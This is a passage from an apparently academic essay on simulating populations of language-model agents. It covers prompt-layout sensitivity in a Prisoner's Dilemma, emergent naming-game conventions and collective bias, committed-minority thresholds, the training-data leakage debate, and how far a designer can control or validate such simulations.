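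Cost partly explains the single runs. In their example, 100 agents make ten calls each at every one of 100 steps, or 100,000 calls in all. With short messages and the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025, a run costs $5. Trying ten values of each of two parameters, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, it would cost $100,000. (The review prints half a million, but its own prices give the lower figure.)

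The review covers papers found by March 2025, and one person classified them, so it can't describe the whole field today. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for 2026 alone. It describes validation as still heavily under-addressed relative to the number of papers.

### The same persona in prose and in bullet points

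A simulation may resemble human behaviour with only one wording of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

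Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the layout varied, between plain prose, a descriptive bullet list and a table. Two copies of gpt-5.2 playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose, over 30 runs of each. The gap was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2. A researcher who used only deepseek-v3.2 would have concluded that layout makes no difference.

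Some choices mattered much less, such as how the prompt presented the history of the game, which mostly shifted cooperation by under 10 points. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend matching the checks to the claim, with modest checks for a simulation that only suggests a hypothesis, more for a claim about a mechanism, and the most for advice on policy. They also separate changes that should matter, such as who is connected to whom, from changes that should not, such as the use of bullet points. Researchers may learn where a finding holds by seeing how it varies with the network, but a finding that varies with the use of bullet points depends on the implementation.

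This is sound advice, but robustness can't replace human data. Language models learn from much of the same text, so several of them could agree on a result that is false of people.

### Conventions among language models

When a simulation is meant to study the agents themselves, their differences from people are no longer a weakness. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied whether a group of language-model agents can settle on a shared name without anyone coordinating them. They used the naming game, which researchers had already used to study conventions in theory and among people.

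At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population. The program shuffles the list for each agent every time, so that the order can't favour any letter.

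Most runs had 24 agents and ten letters. Populations built from each of four models reached agreement, and three of the four did so by about the fifteenth round of play across the population. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations given lists of up to 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when agents with empty memories showed no preference. In one test, agents using Llama-3.1 chose between Q and M. With empty memories, they chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. After one interaction, they still chose M about half the time. After two, they chose it 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely memories.

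Part of this shift came from agents whose first two attempts had failed. These agents chose M next 85% of the time if their latest partner had chosen M, but chose Q next only 45% of the time if their latest partner had chosen Q. Each choice of M gave other agents another reason to choose M, so the difference could build up across the population.

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents. The agents are individually unbiased when their memories are empty. But the researchers found the 85% and 45% by giving a single agent particular memories, so the imbalance was already present in one agent's responses. Interacting gave the agents the memories that revealed it. A designer could find such a bias by testing a single agent, but only with the right memories.

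### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Next, the researchers started with populations that already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other one. Experiments with people had suggested that about a quarter of a group is enough to overturn a convention. In the language-model populations, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter was established. The lower figure comes from populations of 48, where 2% is a single agent. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

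A later comparison of many models also found no common threshold. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that two models abandoned their convention when 20% of agents were committed, and five needed 30% or more. Two others kept theirs at every share tested, and two never formed one. These agents would be poor substitutes for people in a study of how minorities change norms. But an engineer who plans to deploy one of the models would want to know its threshold, whether or not it resembles a human one.

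The same benchmark shows that agents can agree without negotiating when they start with the same preference. With five models, the agents chose the first of the ten listed names in every one of the first twenty interactions. Similarly, when Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that a convention has formed, unless the researcher has checked what the agents prefer before they interact.

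### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, proposed instead that the agents may have agreed by reproducing a known result, rather than by arriving at a convention themselves. The naming game is a well-known experiment, so descriptions of it are probably in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that everyone would end up choosing the same thing.

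Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models had identified the situation as a two-player game. In their own test, every model did so in every reply. In a population, sticking to the first successful letter would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters. The standard advice also doesn't explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention, or why Llama-3.1 populations switch without any committed agents.

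The reply is convincing about these details, but it doesn't rule out that training data contributed to the agreement. That possibility matters if the agents stand for people, because a memorised result adds no evidence about people. It matters less if the question is what a group of these models will do, because deployed copies will have learned the same tendencies from the same text.

### Does building the population give control?

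In Primiero's account, the designer is "the privileged knower of the model in virtue of being its creator". But even the author of a simple rule may fail to foresee its results, and the designer of a language-model population hasn't written the rule its agents follow. The company that trained the model chose the data and the training method, but it didn't write the rule either. Because of this epistemic opacity, the designer has to find out by experiment what each change to a prompt does.

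The designer can still change the prompt, memory and protocol at will, but controllability in Primiero's sense also requires being able to steer the simulation in a predictable direction. The persona experiment shows that freedom to make changes does not guarantee predictable results. A change that the designer would expect to have no effect turned a mostly cooperative pair into a mostly uncooperative one.

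The choice of model is another parameter with effects that are hard to predict. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's convention takes over. The study leaves open whether researchers can measure this influence outside the population and use it to predict which agent will steer the group before a run begins.

A designer can also lose control of the agents without changing anything. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are successive versions of one model, yet only the later one abandoned the weaker letter spontaneously. If a provider replaces one version with another, every agent's rule changes even though the designer's code does not. *ODD+LLM* (2026) proposes a standard for specifying the behaviour of language-model agents so that others can reproduce a simulation. A full specification would make such a change easier to detect,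 but it wouldn't let the designer predict the effect.

### At what level does the designer know an agent?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer might choose a level of abstraction with three variables: the agent's goal, the history of play and the agent's next move. The goal has the same value whether it is written as prose, a bullet list or a table. But gpt-5.2 behaves very differently across these formats, so the three variables don't determine even the probabilities of its next move. The designer can add layout as a variable, but has no complete list of the features of a text that may affect a model.

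For a very small task, a researcher can measure the agent's rule and write it down. If the agent and its partner each choose one of two letters, a remembered interaction has four possible contents, and a memory that holds five interactions has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents when full. The researcher could give the model each full memory 100 times, which takes about 100,000 calls, and record how often it chooses each letter. With ten letters, there would be 100⁵, or ten billion, full memories.

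*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live calls with rules that researchers had extracted from four language models for the game with two names. The extracted rules closely reproduced the behaviour of direct simulations and made larger populations and longer runs practical. For the purposes of this game, the agent is no longer opaque, because the rules show how it responds to each memory. But this knowledge is narrow, because a new prompt or model version requires new measurements, and an agent that holds open-ended conversations has too many possible memories to list.

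### Is there a formal benchmark?

The classical naming game can serve as a point of comparison for populations of language-model agents. In its deterministic form, each agent keeps a list of names, and a listener accepts a proposed name if and only if it is already on the listener's list. The theory predicts that the time to agreement grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so a population four times as large takes eight times as long to agree.

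*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses a language model to make the listener's decision. The model receives the list and the proposed name, and outputs yes or no. It can depart from the ideal rule by rejecting a name on the list or accepting one that isn't there. Researchers can count both kinds of error and study how they change the group's behaviour. The ideal rule is close to Primiero's idea of a benchmark because it exists before the run and the agents can fail to follow it. But a designer who wanted agents to follow this rule could write it in one line of code instead of using a language model.

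Other theories start from how the models behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) develops a mean-field theory of the naming game. Small populations can settle on either convention by chance. Above a critical size, which depends on the model, the simulations match the theory's predictions of which convention will win from a given start. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits a formula from the physics of magnets to populations of 20 to 500 agents, with one parameter for the pull of the majority and another for the bias towards an opinion.

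These theories are useful for predicting how larger populations will behave, and a run that departs sharply from them may indicate a bug. But researchers estimate the theories' parameters from the agents' replies, so a theory that fits well will include any harmful bias the agents have. Designers therefore can't use the theories to decide how an ideal implementation should behave, and have to specify separately which outcomes are acceptable.

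### When control of the protocol is enough

Some guarantees don't depend on the agents' rule. Suppose the two traffic lights at the crossing are language-model agents, and each requests red or green on its turn. The designer adds ordinary code that refuses a request for green while the other light is green. If both lights start red, one can prove that they are never green together, whatever the models reply.

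The proof doesn't show that traffic will move, because both agents might request red forever. The designer could make this provable by adding a timer that overrules the agents, but each such guarantee takes a decision away from the language model. The approach works best when the designer can state exactly what must never happen and the code can prevent it.

Protocol control may also be enough to compare designs. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed 16 agents on eight networks, each with three links per agent, and varied how much the agents remembered. The designer of a real system would control both the network and the memory completely. If one network led to faster agreement across several models and prompt wordings, the designer would have a good reason to prefer it, even without understanding the models. Some evidence suggests that such patterns can be stable.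 *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* cites a study of agents on a grid in which rewording the prompt changed the measured parameters but left the overall behaviour much the same. The paper's own experiments did not vary the prompt systematically.

Quantitative questions are harder to answer. An engineer may need to know how many of 24 agents an attacker would have to take over to impose a new convention. Under almost the same protocol, the number ranged from none to 16, depending on the model and the convention. The protocol determines how the agents exchange letters, but the number depends on how each model weighs a disagreement against its memory. The engineer would have to measure it for the specific model, prompt and convention.

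Primiero's definition of a simulation has the same difficulty, because it requires a valid and correct model of the planned system. If that model contains only the protocol, it doesn't give the right values for anything that depends on the agents' choices. If it also includes the language model, the designer can state only part of the system's model and has to estimate the rest from the agents' replies. The definition could count measured behaviour as part of the model, within the range of prompts and memories tested. The designer would then know the agents partly through experiment, as a scientist knows a natural system.

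### Simulating with the model that will be deployed

An engineer can run the deployed language model in the simulation, which avoids errors caused by differences between the simulated agents and the real ones. Suppose a landlord plans to handle repairs with a team of agents, in which one reads tenants' messages, another chooses a tradesperson and a third books the visit. The engineer can test the team with the same version of the model and the same prompts, memory and settings. The e-pucks' simulator likewise ran the same control programs as the robots.

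The agents' histories also have to be realistic. The preference for M appeared only after two interactions, so a test in which every agent starts with an empty memory could miss a bias that develops during a week of work. If the tradespeople's firms use agents built on other models, the engineer would have to include those agents too, since a stronger model's conventions may displace those of the others.

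Some tools need little modelling. The engineer can connect the agents to a test copy of the booking software, which will respond much as the real software does. But the copy will be a poor guide if it never slows down, loses a connection or receives two bookings at once. The simulation also has to represent what happens outside the software, such as a plumber who arrives late or finds a different fault from the one the tenant described.

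The tenants are the hardest part to represent. If the engineer uses another language model to play them, the simulation again contains agents that stand for people and needs validation against human data. Larooij and Törnberg report that language models tend to write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do. A simulated tenant might explain that the kitchen tap has leaked since Tuesday, while a real one might write only "it's happening again". Agents that handle the first message well may fail on the second, which would be a reality gap caused by the simulated tenants.

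Recorded messages from real tenants would help, but only up to the agent's first reply. If the agent asks a question that nobody asked in the original conversation, the recording contains no answer. The engineer could use recordings to test how the agents understand a request, and a small trial with real tenants to test the conversations that follow.
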